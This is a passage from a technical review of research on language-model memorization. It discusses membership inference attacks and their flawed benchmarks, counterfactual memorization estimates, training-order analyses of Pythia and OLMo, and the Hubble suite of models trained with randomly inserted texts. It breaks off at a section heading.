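Pythia's corpus, the Pile, allows a cleaner comparison because its creators split it at random into a training part and a test part, and Pythia trained only on the first. On texts drawn directly from the two parts, Meeus and colleagues' blind classifier scored between 0.48 and 0.55.

In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) ran five attacks on this split, against models of up to 12 billion parameters. No attack reached an AUC of 0.6 on any source except GitHub. For the largest model trained on deduplicated data, the AUC over the whole Pile was 0.513 for plain loss, 0.515 for zlib and 0.521 for Min-K%. The best result, 0.558, came from subtracting the loss of another company's model on the same text.

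Duan and colleagues suggest that one pass over a huge corpus leaves little trace of a typical text. In support, they found that attacks on a separate family of models worked better when those models had made more passes over their data. They also point out that many non-members partly overlap with the training data. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in the Wikipedia test texts also occurred in the training data, compared with 76.9% for GitHub.

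Removing non-members that overlap heavily with the training data improves the attacks' results, but it also means that members and non-members are no longer split at random. After a strict filter removed texts with more than 20% overlap, Meeus and colleagues' blind classifier reached 0.78 on medical papers and 0.86 on GitHub. Even after a mild filter, it reached 0.68 on GitHub, not far below the 0.72 of Duan and colleagues' best attack there. The one apparent success on Pythia may therefore be due more to the filter than to memorization.

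Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *CheckMIABench* that filtering after the split is a problem because it applies different selection rules to the training and test texts. If a rare document has two copies and both fall in the training part, deduplication removes one, but if both fall in the test part, both survive because the filter compares test texts only with training texts.

### What later work found

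Newer datasets have the same problem. *FiMMIA* (Emelyanov, Kudriashov and Fenogenova, December 2025) applied blind classifiers to several of them. On WikiMIA-24, an updated WikiMIA, the blind classifier reached an AUC of 0.999, against 0.998 for the best published attack. On WikiMIA-hard it reached 0.577, below the best attack's 0.640, so that dataset has less of the problem but is not free of it. On a set of images that included generated ones, it reached 0.999, against 0.840 for the best attack.

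Although a blind classifier that succeeds proves that the groups differ, their result on LAION-MI shows that one can miss a shift if it uses the wrong features. Their classifier used features of the images and caught 1.1% of members at a 1% false-positive rate, about what guessing would give. Das and colleagues had caught 8.9% using the captions.

When the comparison is clean, the common scores are mostly close to guessing. In *A Statistical and Multi-Perspective Revisiting of the Membership Inference Attack*, Chen, Han and Miyao (2025) tested most methods in 5,760 experiments each on Pythia and OLMo models, varying the source, text length and model size. Most AUCs were between 0.50 and 0.52. Fewer than a tenth exceeded 0.55, though one reached 0.92. Some of these outliers are probably noise. With 100 members and 100 non-members, the smallest sets allowed, guessing would exceed 0.55 about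 one time in nine. But noise would not explain why Min-K%++ had 11 outliers on the 410-million-parameter Pythia model and 173 on the 12-billion-parameter one. Chen and colleagues also found that the best threshold changed with the model and the kind of text. AUC doesn't reflect this difficulty because it needs no threshold, but anyone using a score to claim that a text was in the training data has to choose one.

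Wang and colleagues avoided the overlap filter by using training order. They took Pythia checkpoints from just before the end of the first pass over the data and compared texts already used in training with texts not yet used. Since the order was random, the two groups differed only by chance, and blind classifiers had AUCs between 0.490 and 0.505. Six attacks on five model sizes had AUCs between 0.487 and 0.513. The standard errors were about 0.013, so the experiment could have missed a true AUC of 0.52, but not one of 0.6.

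*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, October 2026) reports better results for the attacks. It drew texts from nine sources across all stages of OLMo 2's training, including the later stages on selected data, and discarded non-members that shared 20% or more of their 13-token sequences with the corpus. An optimization program then picked members to match the remaining non-members in length and word frequencies and, where possible, in date and quality. Blind classifiers scored between 0.48 and 0.52. Among 15 attacks that needed no labelled examples, the best was zlib, one of the oldest, with an average AUC of 0.68. Min-K% scored 0.66, plain loss 0.65 and Min-K%++ only 0.56.

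Much of this success came from purpose-built maths problems. The more effective attacks averaged 0.86 on those and 0.59 on everything else. One set of maths problems occurred only 1.5 times on average and was still easier to detect than web pages that occurred nine times, so the number of copies does not explain the gap. Reworded versions of the problems elsewhere in the corpus, which a count of copies would miss, might explain some of it.

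Another reason for caution about the 0.68 is that members may contain more stock phrases than non-members. The overlap filter applied to non-members, and the matching did not cover how much of a member's phrasing recurs elsewhere in the corpus. A model can predict stock phrases easily whether or not it has stored that particular text. A bag-of-words classifier could miss this difference because it ignores word order.

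Shi and colleagues also built a version with unmatched members to measure how a shift changes the scores. On the same collection of mathematical web pages, the shift raised the AUC of plain loss by 0.29 and lowered that of zlib by 0.31. The largest change for any attack was 0.42. A flawed dataset can therefore make a useless attack look good or hide one that works, and it can't show which of two attacks is better.

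### Attacks that train their own models

All these scores come from a single finished model, so perhaps they are just weak. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tested this by training over 4,000 models of 10 million to 1 billion parameters. Their attack, LiRA, uses reference models built like the target. Each reference model trains on a random half of a pool of texts, so any given text is in the training data of about half of them. For a text on which the target model has loss ℓ, the score is

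$$\Lambda = \frac{p(\ell \mid \text{trained with the text})}{p(\ell \mid \text{trained without it})}$$

The attacker estimates the two probabilities from the losses of the two groups of reference models. A ratio above 1 is evidence that the text was in the training data. The comparison corrects for the difficulty of each text because it uses the same text for all the models.

With 128 reference models and one pass over the data, the AUC was between 0.547 and 0.699, depending on model size, but bigger models were not consistently easier to attack. Repetition made more difference. For a 44-million-parameter model, the AUC was 0.620 after one pass over its whole dataset and 0.744 after two passes over half of it. These results fit Duan and colleagues' explanation. Models retain some information about individual texts, but usually too little after a single exposure to support confident guesses.

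LiRA detected texts that the model was very unlikely to reproduce. Of the 1,000 texts with the highest scores on a 140-million-parameter model, 713 had been in the training data. Extracting even the easiest of these would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. A small drop in loss can show that a text was in the training data without making the model likely to output it, so membership and extraction tests can give different results for the same model and both be correct.

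An attack's usefulness in practice also depends on what fraction of the candidate texts are members. Suppose an attack detects 10% of members at a 1% false-positive rate. About 91% of the texts it flags are members if half the candidates are, but only about 9% if one candidate in a hundred is. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026), which is not specific to language models, reports this kind of drop in precision for models trained with standard precautions against overfitting. It recommends LiRA for ranking texts by risk, but warns against treating the few highest scores from one run as a reliable list of members.

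### Can an attack prove that a model trained on a text?

Better scores and cleaner benchmarks would not settle a lawsuit, according to Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*. An author who accuses a developer has to show that the evidence would be unlikely if the developer had not used the text. If *x* is the text, *D* the training data and *S* the set of scores that count as proof, the false-positive rate is

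$$\text{FPR} = \Pr_{f \sim \text{Train}(D \setminus \{x\})}\left[\text{score}(f, x) \in S\right]$$

The probability is over models *f* trained on everything except *x*. Estimating it requires training such models, which is impossible when the data and training method are secret, and too expensive even when they are known.

The usual substitute is to keep the model and change the text, counting how often the test flags known non-members. Zhang and colleagues give an extreme example of how this can fail. Suppose half of all models trained without *x* happen to give it a loss of 0, while every other unseen text always has a loss of 1. A test that flags any loss below 0.5 then has an actual false-positive rate of 50% for *x*, but the estimate from the other texts is zero.

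They accept one way of using other texts. Before publication, the author writes down a set of equally suitable candidates, draws one at random and publishes only that one. Later, the author ranks all the candidates by the model's loss and claims training only if the published one is among the *k* lowest. With *N* candidates,

$$\text{FPR} \le \frac{k}{N}$$

The bound comes from counting ranks, as it did for matched controls, with ties counted against the author. Here the author's random draw replaces the assumption that the texts are comparable, as long as the model does not depend on which candidate the author drew. With 1,000 candidates and *k* = 10, the bound is 1%.

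The condition that the model must not depend on the draw is strict. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could equally have called him Leo Osborne, and that a developer then removed every excerpt of the books from the training data. The model would still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability than "Leo Osborne" in the text, because it was trained on reviews, fan pages and encyclopedia articles. The same objection applies to comparing a published article with its unpublished drafts, which also tend to be less polished.

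Three kinds of evidence pass this test. The first is a canary, a random string placed where nobody is likely to quote it, such as a web page's hidden code. The second is a watermark, which uses a random key to favour certain words throughout a text, so that a model trained on the text shows a detectable preference for them. The third is extraction of a long, unpredictable passage, which passes on the assumption that there were far more plausible continuations than prompts tried. That assumption is informal, and it fails for templates and common phrases.

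Zhang and colleagues require a guarantee about one chosen text, which Cooper and colleagues' matched controls don't provide. The controls limit only an average error rate, and how well they do so depends on the quality of the matching. The impossibility argument is therefore strongest in a dispute over a single document and a secret model. It doesn't rule out measuring how common memorization is in a population of texts. Zhang and colleagues also accept membership inference in laboratory studies, where researchers can train models with and without a text.

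Choosing the inserted strings at random protects against false accusations, but the test can still be weak because the model may not memorize them. Meeus and colleagues ran attacks on synthetic sequences that an earlier project had inserted into the training data of CroissantLLM, a 1.3-billion-parameter model. The non-members came from the same generator. The attack that compares the model's loss with that of Llama 2 had an AUC of 0.54 for sequences inserted 10 times, no better than a blind classifier. The AUC rose to 0.62 at 100 insertions and 0.70 at 1,000.

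An experimenter who controls training should assign texts at random before the run begins. Wang and colleagues recommend removing duplicates from the whole corpus before splitting it into training and held-out texts. Both groups have then passed through the same selection, and apart from chance they differ only in whether the model trained on them. This adds little work because one training run is enough. If nobody sets texts aside beforehand, texts collected later can only approximate the missing comparison group, and the approximation may not be good enough even if a blind classifier finds no difference.

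## Estimating the effect of a text from many models or from one model's data order

The two groups of models that LiRA uses, trained with and without a text, can also show how much the text changed them. This quantity is counterfactual memorization, which Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, adapted from earlier work on classifiers. For a text *x*, it is

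$$\text{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{S \ni x}\left[M(A(S), x)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{S' \not\ni x}\left[M(A(S'), x)\right]$$

Here *S* is a random subset of the corpus that contains *x*, and *S′* is a random subset that does not. *A* is the training procedure, so *A*(*S*) is the model trained on *S*. *M* measures how well a model predicts *x*. Zhang and colleagues used accuracy per token. They gave the model the true text up to each position and checked whether its most probable next token was correct. 𝔼 is an average over the choice of subset and the randomness in training, such as the starting parameters and the order of the data.

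The second term covers everything a model can predict about *x* from grammar, common knowledge and similar documents. Subtracting it leaves what training on *x* itself added.

Suppose a researcher trains eight models, each on a random quarter of a corpus, and a certain news report falls into two of the quarters. The two models that trained on the report predict 70% and 60% of its tokens, an average of 65%. The other six predict 30%, 35%, 25%, 30%, 35% and 25%, an average of 30%. The report's score is 0.65 − 0.30 = 0.35. The same eight models also give a score for every other text in the corpus, although they divide into different groups each time. With more invented figures, three texts might compare like this:

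| Text | Accuracy with the text | Accuracy without it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| News report | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Notice written from a template | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.03 |
| Garbled characters | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

Both texts score low, the notice because models can predict it without training on it, and the garbled text because even the models that trained on it did not learn it.

### Four hundred models for each corpus

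Comparing one model trained with a text to one trained without it is a poor way to measure the text's effect, because chance differences between two training runs are much larger than the effect of one document among two million. Every document would also need its own pair of models. Training many models on random subsets of the data avoids both problems. Zhang and colleagues trained 400 models on each of three corpora (news articles, web pages and English Wikipedia), using the first 2.1 million documents of each. Every model had about 112 million parameters and made 60 passes over its own random 25% of the documents. Each document was therefore in the training data of roughly 100 models and absent from that of the other 300.

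To check whether 400 models were enough, the researchers ranked the documents using separate, smaller sets of models and compared the rankings. Rankings from sets of six models differed considerably, but with sets of 96 the correlation was close to 1.

On the news corpus, the models correctly predicted 47.6% of tokens in their own training documents and 31.1% in the validation set, a gap of 16.5 percentage points. The average score should be close to this gap, since models that lacked a document predict it about as well as validation text. The reported distribution is consistent with this estimate. During training, the score never rose above 0.2 for 85% of the news documents, and it stayed below 0.1 for only 0.5% of them.

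Unusual text scored highest. A news item in all capitals about job discrimination against Jews scored 0.65, and a recipe for pork and noodle soup and a page that mixed Arabic with English each scored about 0.58. Reports of specific events came next, such as one about a Texas school that withdrew a student's suspension, which scored 0.28. Notices that announced new stock options for one company after another in the same words scored near the bottom, at 0.036.

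Near-duplicates lower the score. Among the roughly 38,000 news documents with at least one near-duplicate, the number of near-duplicates had a correlation of −0.39 with the score. Extraction, by contrast, succeeds more often as the number of copies grows. When each model is trained on a 25% subset, a model trained without a document still has a 25% chance of having been trained on its one near-duplicate, or a 94% chance of having been trained on at least one of ten. In those cases, the model's accuracy on the document is high even though the document was left out. A licence header with thousands of variants would score near zero, even though models reproduce it readily, because no single copy makes much difference.

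The method takes a lot of compute. The three corpora required 1,200 training runs, even with models far smaller than GPT-3. These models also made sixty passes over their data, whereas large models are often trained on most of their data only once, so the size of these scores is little guide to commercial systems. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes approximating the loss of a retrained model with the loss on unseen strings of similar frequency, which takes less compute. Comparable strings were easy to find in its experiments because the training strings came from a known probability distribution, but a novel or a private letter has no obvious equivalent.

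### Two models trained on complementary halves

Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TRAP*, reduced the number of models to two. They studied fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset, and wanted to know when it makes a model store private details. They split the dataset at random into equal halves and trained one model on each with the same recipe. For a text in the first model's half, they computed its "target reference advantage":

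$$\text{TRA}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left[\log p_{\text{target}}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) - \log p_{\text{ref}}(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right]$$

The target model was trained on *x* and the reference model was not. *n* is the number of tokens under study, such as those of a phone number. If the target gives each of these tokens a probability of 0.5 and the reference gives each 0.05, the advantage is ln 10, or about 2.3. The two models can swap roles, so one pair is enough to score every text in the dataset.

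This advantage is an unbiased estimate of counterfactual memorization, with log-probability as the measure and half the data as the subset size, so its average over many random splits and training runs would be the true value. This is because the half containing *x* is a random draw from the subsets averaged in the first term of the formula, and the other half is a random draw from those averaged in the second. A single pair of models can still give an estimate that is far off. If the true effect for the phone number were 1.0, three splits might give 2.3, 0.5 and 0.2, and a researcher with one pair would see only one of these. Averaging over many texts helps, but any quirk of the two runs affects all the texts at once.

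The equality fails when the two models are trained differently. The method Ustaomeroglu and colleagues propose, also called TRAP, has this problem because it uses the advantage as a penalty. It increases the target's loss whenever the target's probability for a token exceeds the reference's by more than a set margin. The reference trains without the penalty, so the difference between the final models combines the effect of the text with the effect of the penalty. A pretrained base model would also be a poor reference because it has never learned the fine-tuning task, so ordinary progress on the task would look like memorization.

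One of their experiments, which shows what the comparison removes, used job applicants' files in which an unstated rule determined each applicant's portal number from six facts in the file. The models learned an easy rule within a few passes and had memorized almost none of the numbers when validation loss was lowest. When the rule was too hard, the models stored the numbers individually. The experiment recreates the 2<sup>100</sup> problem in trained models, with the rule's difficulty set in advance. The result averages several membership scores, including the two-model score.

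### One run with many starting points

Averaging over hundreds of models takes a lot of compute, and *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* points out that it also measures what an architecture tends to memorize, not what a particular model memorized. Biderman and colleagues make a similar distinction in data attribution, the search for the training examples behind a behaviour. Estimating an example's effect by retraining on reshuffled data is different from estimating its effect on one actual run, partly because the effect depends on when the example appeared in training.

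To study one actual run, the researchers behind *Causal Estimation* used the order of its data. In a single pass, the model trains on each batch (the texts behind one update of the parameters) at a known step. Its loss on the batch falls, but some of that fall would have happened anyway, because the model is improving on all text. The fall in loss on held-out texts, which never enter training, estimates this part. Economists call the method difference-in-differences. Let $L_c(g)$ be the average loss at checkpoint *c* on texts the model trained on at step *g*, and $L_c(\infty)$ the average loss on held-out texts. The estimated memorization is

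$$\hat{\tau}_{g,c} = \left[L_{g-1}(g) - L_c(g)\right] - \left[L_{g-1}(\infty) - L_c(\infty)\right]$$

With four made-up losses, the calculation looks like this:

| | Just before the step | Just after | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts in the batch | 2.90 | 2.60 | 0.30 |
| Held-out texts | 2.80 | 2.75 | 0.05 |

The estimate is the fall in loss on the batch minus the fall on the held-out texts, or 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25. Comparing only the losses after the step would give 2.75 − 2.60 = 0.15, which is too low because the batch was harder before the step. Suppose that at a much later checkpoint the losses are 2.62 for the batch and 2.65 for the held-out texts. The falls since just before the step are then 0.28 and 0.15, so the estimate is 0.13. About half the memorization has gone even though the loss on the batch has hardly changed, because by now the model would have predicted those texts better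 even without training on them.

This reasoning needs two assumptions. The first, parallel trends, is that without training on the batch, the model's average loss on it would have changed by as much as its loss on the held-out texts did. The two groups may still differ in difficulty. Random ordering makes this assumption plausible, but uneven removal of duplicates could violate it. If the training data has no near-duplicates but some held-out texts have near-copies in it, the loss on those texts will fall when the model trains on the copies, and the estimate for the batch will be too low.

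No anticipation means that training on a batch has no effect on the model before that training step. This is almost guaranteed in a first pass over the data, since the parameters at step 999 cannot depend on the batch at step 1,000. It fails in a second pass because the model has already trained on the text. The main analysis of Pythia therefore stops at step 95,000, where the first pass over the deduplicated corpus ended.

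An estimate from one run applies to groups of texts, because *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* averages over documents to describe a single model. Zhang and colleagues could score individual documents because they averaged over many models.

### How long Pythia models retained a batch

Pythia's developers had saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, so the researchers didn't need to train any models, and they treated all the texts from each 1,000-step block as one group. They sampled 100 sequences of about 2,000 tokens from each block, added 2,000 held-out sequences, and measured the loss on all of them at every checkpoint of the first pass.

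The immediate effect of training on a block rose and fell with the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters. Pythia's learning rate rises briefly at the start and then declines for the rest of the run. Larger models retained more of the effect, while the 70-million-parameter model showed no lasting memorization that the method could detect. On average, memorization fell for about 25,000 steps after training on a block and then levelled off.

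By the end of the first pass, the estimates for many blocks no longer differed reliably from zero, and the last blocks had the strongest traces. An estimate from 100 sequences can miss a small effect, so the model may not have forgotten the other blocks entirely. The pattern over time was similar enough across model sizes that the 410-million-parameter model's pattern predicted the 12-billion-parameter model's. The patterns of the two smallest models predicted it less well, possibly because their training was unstable.

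Comparing Pythia models of different sizes can't isolate the effect of size, because the models also differ in learning rate. The table of settings in *Pythia* lists a rate of 0.001 for the smallest model and 0.00012 for the largest. Smaller updates overwrite less, so the lower rate may account for some of the larger models' better retention. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues fine-tuned models of different sizes on student essays. The largest model memorized the most when all sizes shared a learning rate, and the least after the researchers lowered its rate. They found no consistent effect of size at the point of lowest validation loss. These fine-tuning results may not carry over to pretraining.

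### Does later text leave a stronger trace?

The strong traces of the last blocks contradict the first analysis of training order in *Pythia*, which found memorized sequences spread evenly over the run. The researchers gave each model the first 32 tokens of every training sequence and counted the sequence as memorized if the model produced the next 32 exactly. They counted the memorized sequences in each batch of 512 and plotted the distribution of these counts against a Poisson distribution, which describes events that occur at random at a constant rate. The fit was extremely good, with and without deduplication.

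A good fit of this kind is weak evidence against a trend. The plot compares how many batches contain three, four or five memorized sequences, but it doesn't show when those batches came in training. Suppose the average count rose steadily from 4.5 at the start of training to 5.5 at the end. Memorization would have increased by more than a fifth, yet the variance of the counts would be about 5.08 instead of the 5.00 that a constant rate implies. That difference would be very hard to see on a plot.

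Exact reproduction is also a coarse measure. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* repeated the same 32-token test on sequences from a published list of those that Pythia models had memorized, and 10–20% were not reproduced. Only a few tokens differed, probably because of tiny numerical differences between computers. A model's loss on a sequence can change long before the model starts or stops reproducing it exactly. *Causal Estimation* measured the loss, and suggests in a footnote that its choice of measure and statistical method explain why its result differs from Pythia's.

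The largest test of order comes from a study with another purpose. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, wanted to help a developer show that someone else's model derives from the developer's own. A palimpsest is a parchment on which new writing covers older writing without fully erasing it. If a model retains later texts better, the probabilities it gives to its training texts should rise slightly with their position in training. For texts $x_1, \dots, x_n$ at training steps $t_1, \dots, t_n$, the test statistic is the rank correlation

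$$\rho\left(\{\log p(x_i)\}, \{t_i\}\right)$$

If the developer shuffled the data at random, a model from an independent run should not show such a correlation. The deduplicated 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia showed one, while the ordinary Pythia of the same size, which was trained on its data in an unrelated order, showed almost none on the same texts. The correlation therefore did not arise just because the later texts were easier to predict.

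The correlations were mostly between 0.001 and 0.1, which is why large samples mattered. By chance, a rank correlation over *n* texts is typically about 1/√*n*. A true correlation of 0.01 would therefore be about the same size as the noise with 10,000 texts, but ten times larger with a million. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested up to a million sequences of 64 tokens per model. They also reduced the noise by subtracting an independent reference model's log-probability for each text, which removes much of the difference in difficulty between texts. This gave comparable results with about a tenth of the data.

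The order of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model's first pass through its data was still detectable after 544 billion further tokens of pretraining. For a later version, it was detectable after 2.3 trillion, although that test used 256 million tokens of training text. Such traces are probably far too faint to detect with the 100 sequences per block in *Causal Estimation*. The test also showed that the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model documented as trained on deduplicated data appears to have been trained on the original data instead. Anyone who relied on that model's documented order would assign texts to the wrong steps.

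These two later studies confirm Pythia's original hypothesis, as Biderman and colleagues say, but only for the probability a model gives to its training texts. Neither repeated the exact-reproduction test with a better analysis of trends, and a correlation of 0.01 would not help predict whether a model will recite a particular paragraph. Hubble, whose developers chose when to insert the texts, provides stronger evidence for strings that models can recite.

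Repetition may also have hidden the effect in Pythia's test. Most of what these models reproduce has many copies scattered through the corpus, so the position of any one copy is a poor guide to when the model last saw the text. Even deduplicating whole documents does not remove every repeated passage. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* supports this explanation. It simulated one training update at each of several Pythia checkpoints, using a batch that included selected sequences, and calculated how each part of the batch changed the loss on those sequences. For memorized sequences with more than five copies, the rest of the batch tended to push the loss back up from early in training, so the model needed repeated exposure to retain them. For those with five copies or fewer, the rest of the batch had almost no effect on average.

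The contrast is suggestive, but each group had only 32 sequences, and the researchers chose them because the final model had memorized them. The sample would therefore have missed rare sequences that later data overwrote.

*Pythia* and *Causal Estimation* give similar practical advice, although their findings differ. *Pythia* recommends placing sensitive text at the beginning of training so that developers can notice memorization before the run ends. *Causal Estimation* recommends placing it early so that the model has more time to forget it.

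### The effect of a text and the tendency to memorize

All these designs isolate the effect of including a text, whether on the text itself or on something else. Zhang and colleagues used the models they already had to calculate how much each training document improved predictions of each validation document. One news agency report about the former pope Benedict XVI had a memorization score of 0.165 and raised accuracy on an almost identical report from another website by 0.121. A report on a turkey recall scored 0.209 but raised accuracy on another outlet's report of the same recall by only 0.036. Documents that scored above 0.4 had less effect on other texts, perhaps because many were oddly formatted and contained little that would help predict other texts.

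*Pythia* also measured an effect on behaviour by repeating the last 7% of training for four models with masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones. The retrained models gave fewer stereotyped answers on a test that links occupations with genders. Each retrained model started from the same checkpoint as its original and saw otherwise identical data, so the pronouns caused the change. But this effect of the texts' content would appear whether the models had stored particular sentences or learned a general pattern.

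These methods don't show how a general tendency to memorize affects a model's other behaviour, such as its reasoning or its accuracy on new questions. The 400 models for one corpus memorized different documents, but they were trained the same way on about the same amount of data, so they should memorize about equally strongly. Difference-in-differences uses a single model, so there is no other model to compare it with.

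Comparing early and late checkpoints would not isolate the effect of memorization on reasoning. Zhang and colleagues' models memorized more with more passes over the training data, but their accuracy on validation text began to fall from about the fifth pass. If a late checkpoint reasoned worse than an early one, the cause could be stronger memorization, poorer generalization or something else about the longer training.

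## Paired models with randomly inserted text: the Hubble suite

The studies in the previous section either trained many small models or relied on the data order of an existing model. For Hubble, Wei and colleagues trained models of up to 8 billion parameters specifically to study memorization. Before training, they randomly chose which texts to insert into the corpus and how many times to insert each one. They also trained a twin of each core model without any of the inserted texts.

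The core of the suite is eight models, one for each combination of two sizes (1 or 8 billion parameters), two corpus lengths (100 or 500 billion tokens) and two versions of the corpus. The standard models trained on web pages from DataComp-LM, a public collection, and the perturbed models trained on the same pages with other texts inserted. All eight have nearly the same architecture as Meta's Llama 3 and use the same peak and final learning rates. The smaller corpus is the first fifth of the larger one in a fixed random order, so both contain the same kind of text.

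### Choosing the texts and inserting them

The inserted texts come from 16 datasets that represent three risks. For copyright, Wei and colleagues inserted 1,000-character passages from Project Gutenberg books and recent Wikipedia articles. They also took pairs of sentences with the same meaning and inserted only one sentence from each pair. For privacy, they inserted invented biographies, court records and chat logs. For benchmark contamination, they inserted test questions with the correct answers.

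Each text was randomly assigned 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 copies, or 0, 1, 16 or 256 in the smaller datasets. The texts with 0 copies are the held-out comparison group. For every text with 256 copies, there are about two with 64, five with 16, ten each with 4 and 1, and 28 with none. By these ratios, the 256-copy texts are about one in 28 of the inserted texts but account for about half of the insertions.

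The copy counts are correct only if the web pages did not already contain the inserted texts. For texts longer than 10 tokens, the researchers searched the corpus and deleted any page that matched. Texts of up to 40 tokens had to match in full. For longer texts, a page matched if it contained a run of half the text's length, and the researchers checked runs starting at every quarter of the length. For an 80-token passage, these runs would be tokens 1–40, 21–60 and 41–80. This removed 7,540 pages, less than 0.002% of the corpus. Short test questions would have matched too many pages, so the researchers instead dropped any question that already appeared word for word in the corpus.

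The search can miss near-duplicates. For example, all three checks would miss a copy of the 80-token passage with only its 30th and 50th tokens changed. But random assignment limits the effect on the comparison, because a text with a remaining near-duplicate was as likely to be held out as any other text in its dataset. These near-duplicates make the held-out texts easier to predict, which tends to hide some memorization, but they don't favour the inserted texts.

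The models trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens, each made up of several documents joined end to end with a marker between them. To insert a text, the researchers picked a sequence, placed the text between two of its documents with a marker on each side, and trimmed the sequence back to 2,048 tokens without cutting the new text. Each sequence received at most one insertion. At each step, the twins therefore trained on the same words, apart from the inserted texts and the words trimmed to make room for them.

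The 818,000 insertions total 79.9 million tokens, or about 98 tokens each. They make up 0.08% of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the larger one. Wei and colleagues kept the share low because Hernandez and colleagues had found in 2022 that a model's performance can suffer when repeated text exceeds 3% of the corpus. The insertions seem not to have hurt performance. On ARC-Easy, a set of science questions that the researchers did not insert, the standard and perturbed 1-billion-parameter models both scored 72% after training on 500 billion tokens. After 100 billion, the standard model scored 69% and the perturbed one 67%.

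### What each comparison isolates

The difference between the two models in a pair is the effect of all the insertions together. For any one text, it includes the effect of training on copies of that text and on other inserted texts of the same kind. For example, the biographies all follow one template, and the perturbed models gave even the held-out biographies a higher probability than the standard models did. No model trained on the held-out biographies, so memorizing them cannot explain the increase.

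The held-out texts make it possible to subtract this shared effect. Suppose that two twins answer these shares of a benchmark correctly (the figures are invented):

| | Standard model | Perturbed model |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out questions | 50% | 56% |
| Questions inserted 16 times | 51% | 81% |

On the inserted questions, the twins differ by 30 points. On the held-out questions they differ by 6, which must come from the other insertions or from chance differences between the two training runs. The effect of a question's own 16 copies is then

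$$(81 - 51) - (56 - 50) = 24 \text{ points}$$

This is the same difference-in-differences calculation, with a twin model in place of an earlier checkpoint. Comparing only the perturbed model's two rows would give 25 points, one point more, because the random draw happened to put slightly easier questions in the 16-copy group. Such differences are small in a large sample, so one model is enough to compare exposure counts.

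The calculation fails if the held-out texts are too similar to the inserted ones. This happened with ELLie, a test of sentences that leave out words the reader must supply. Many of its items share their first sentence and differ only in the question that follows. Wei and colleagues chose the number of copies for each item separately, so an item that was never inserted could closely resemble one inserted 16 times. The standard models scored near zero on ELLie, while the perturbed models scored above 50% even on items with no copies. The researchers concluded that ELLie is not valid for studying dilution. They could have avoided the problem by giving related items the same copy count.

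### Larger corpora weaken memorization

The perturbed models for the two corpus sizes trained on the same inserted texts with the same number of copies. In the model trained on 500 billion tokens, memorization rose more slowly with the number of copies on nearly every task. Wei and colleagues call this dilution and recommend it, along with removing duplicates, as a way to reduce the risk from sensitive text.

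Using the larger corpus changes both the spacing of the copies and the amount of training. A text with 256 copies comes up about once every 190 updates with the smaller corpus and about once every 930 with the larger one, so the effect of each copy has more time to fade before the next. The larger corpus also means five times as much training, which produces a better model. The experiment measures the combined effect, which is what a developer who lengthens training would get, but it can't separate the two causes.

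Scores on test questions are also harder to compare because the model trained on more tokens is better overall. In Wei and colleagues' general evaluations, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 28% on MMLU, a four-option exam in 57 subjects, after 100 billion tokens, and 54% after 500 billion. Guessing gives 25%. In their conference slides, they label the gap between the two perturbed models as the effect of dilution. On a benchmark like MMLU, this raw gap understates how much less the model with more training gained from the copies, because that model would score higher even without them. Each perturbed model should first be compared with its own standard twin.

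Wei and colleagues also make a stronger claim, that memorization depends on how frequent a text is relative to the size of the corpus. If only relative frequency mattered, 64 copies in 500 billion tokens should have about the same effect as 13 in 100 billion. They show that memorization falls when the same number of copies is spread through a larger corpus, but they don't test whether equal relative frequencies lead to about equal memorization.

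Dilution may also work less well in practice. In Hubble, the number of copies stayed fixed as the corpus grew, but a developer who collects five times as many web pages will probably collect more copies of a leaked document or a popular lyric. If the number of copies grows in proportion to the corpus, the text's frequency stays the same.

### Early and late insertion

To study how the timing of insertions affects memorization, Wei and colleagues trained six more 1-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens, each with all its insertions in one half or one quarter of the run. By the end of training, the model that saw the inserted texts only in the first quarter had not memorized them. The model that saw them only in the last quarter memorized them better than a model that saw them throughout the run.

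The density of the copies could explain part of the second result, but it cannot by itself explain why texts inserted late are memorized so well. When 256 copies are confined to a quarter of the run, one appears about every 47 updates instead of every 190. The copies in the first-quarter model were just as dense, but that model no longer had them memorized by the end of training.

The researchers measured memorization in the four quarter models every 2,000 steps, using the Wikipedia passages and news sentences with 256 copies. Memorization rose in each model while the copies were being inserted, then declined in the three models whose insertions ended before training did. The first-quarter model received 36,000 further updates after its last insertion, and most of these were larger than the updates near the end of training because the learning rate falls over the run. The last-quarter model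 trained on its copies at about a quarter of the peak learning rate or less, and had no later training to overwrite them. It therefore had both less time to forget and smaller updates, and an ordinary training run can't separate these two explanations. Separating them would take a run with a constant learning rate.

Wei and colleagues recommend placing sensitive data early in training, and say that forgetting provides a form of privacy. This holds against someone who uses ordinary prompts on the finished model. It is less certain against someone who has the parameters, since Duan and colleagues recovered latent memories from Pythia that could not be found with ordinary prompts. Wei and colleagues treat their measurements as lower bounds on memorization.

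### Model size

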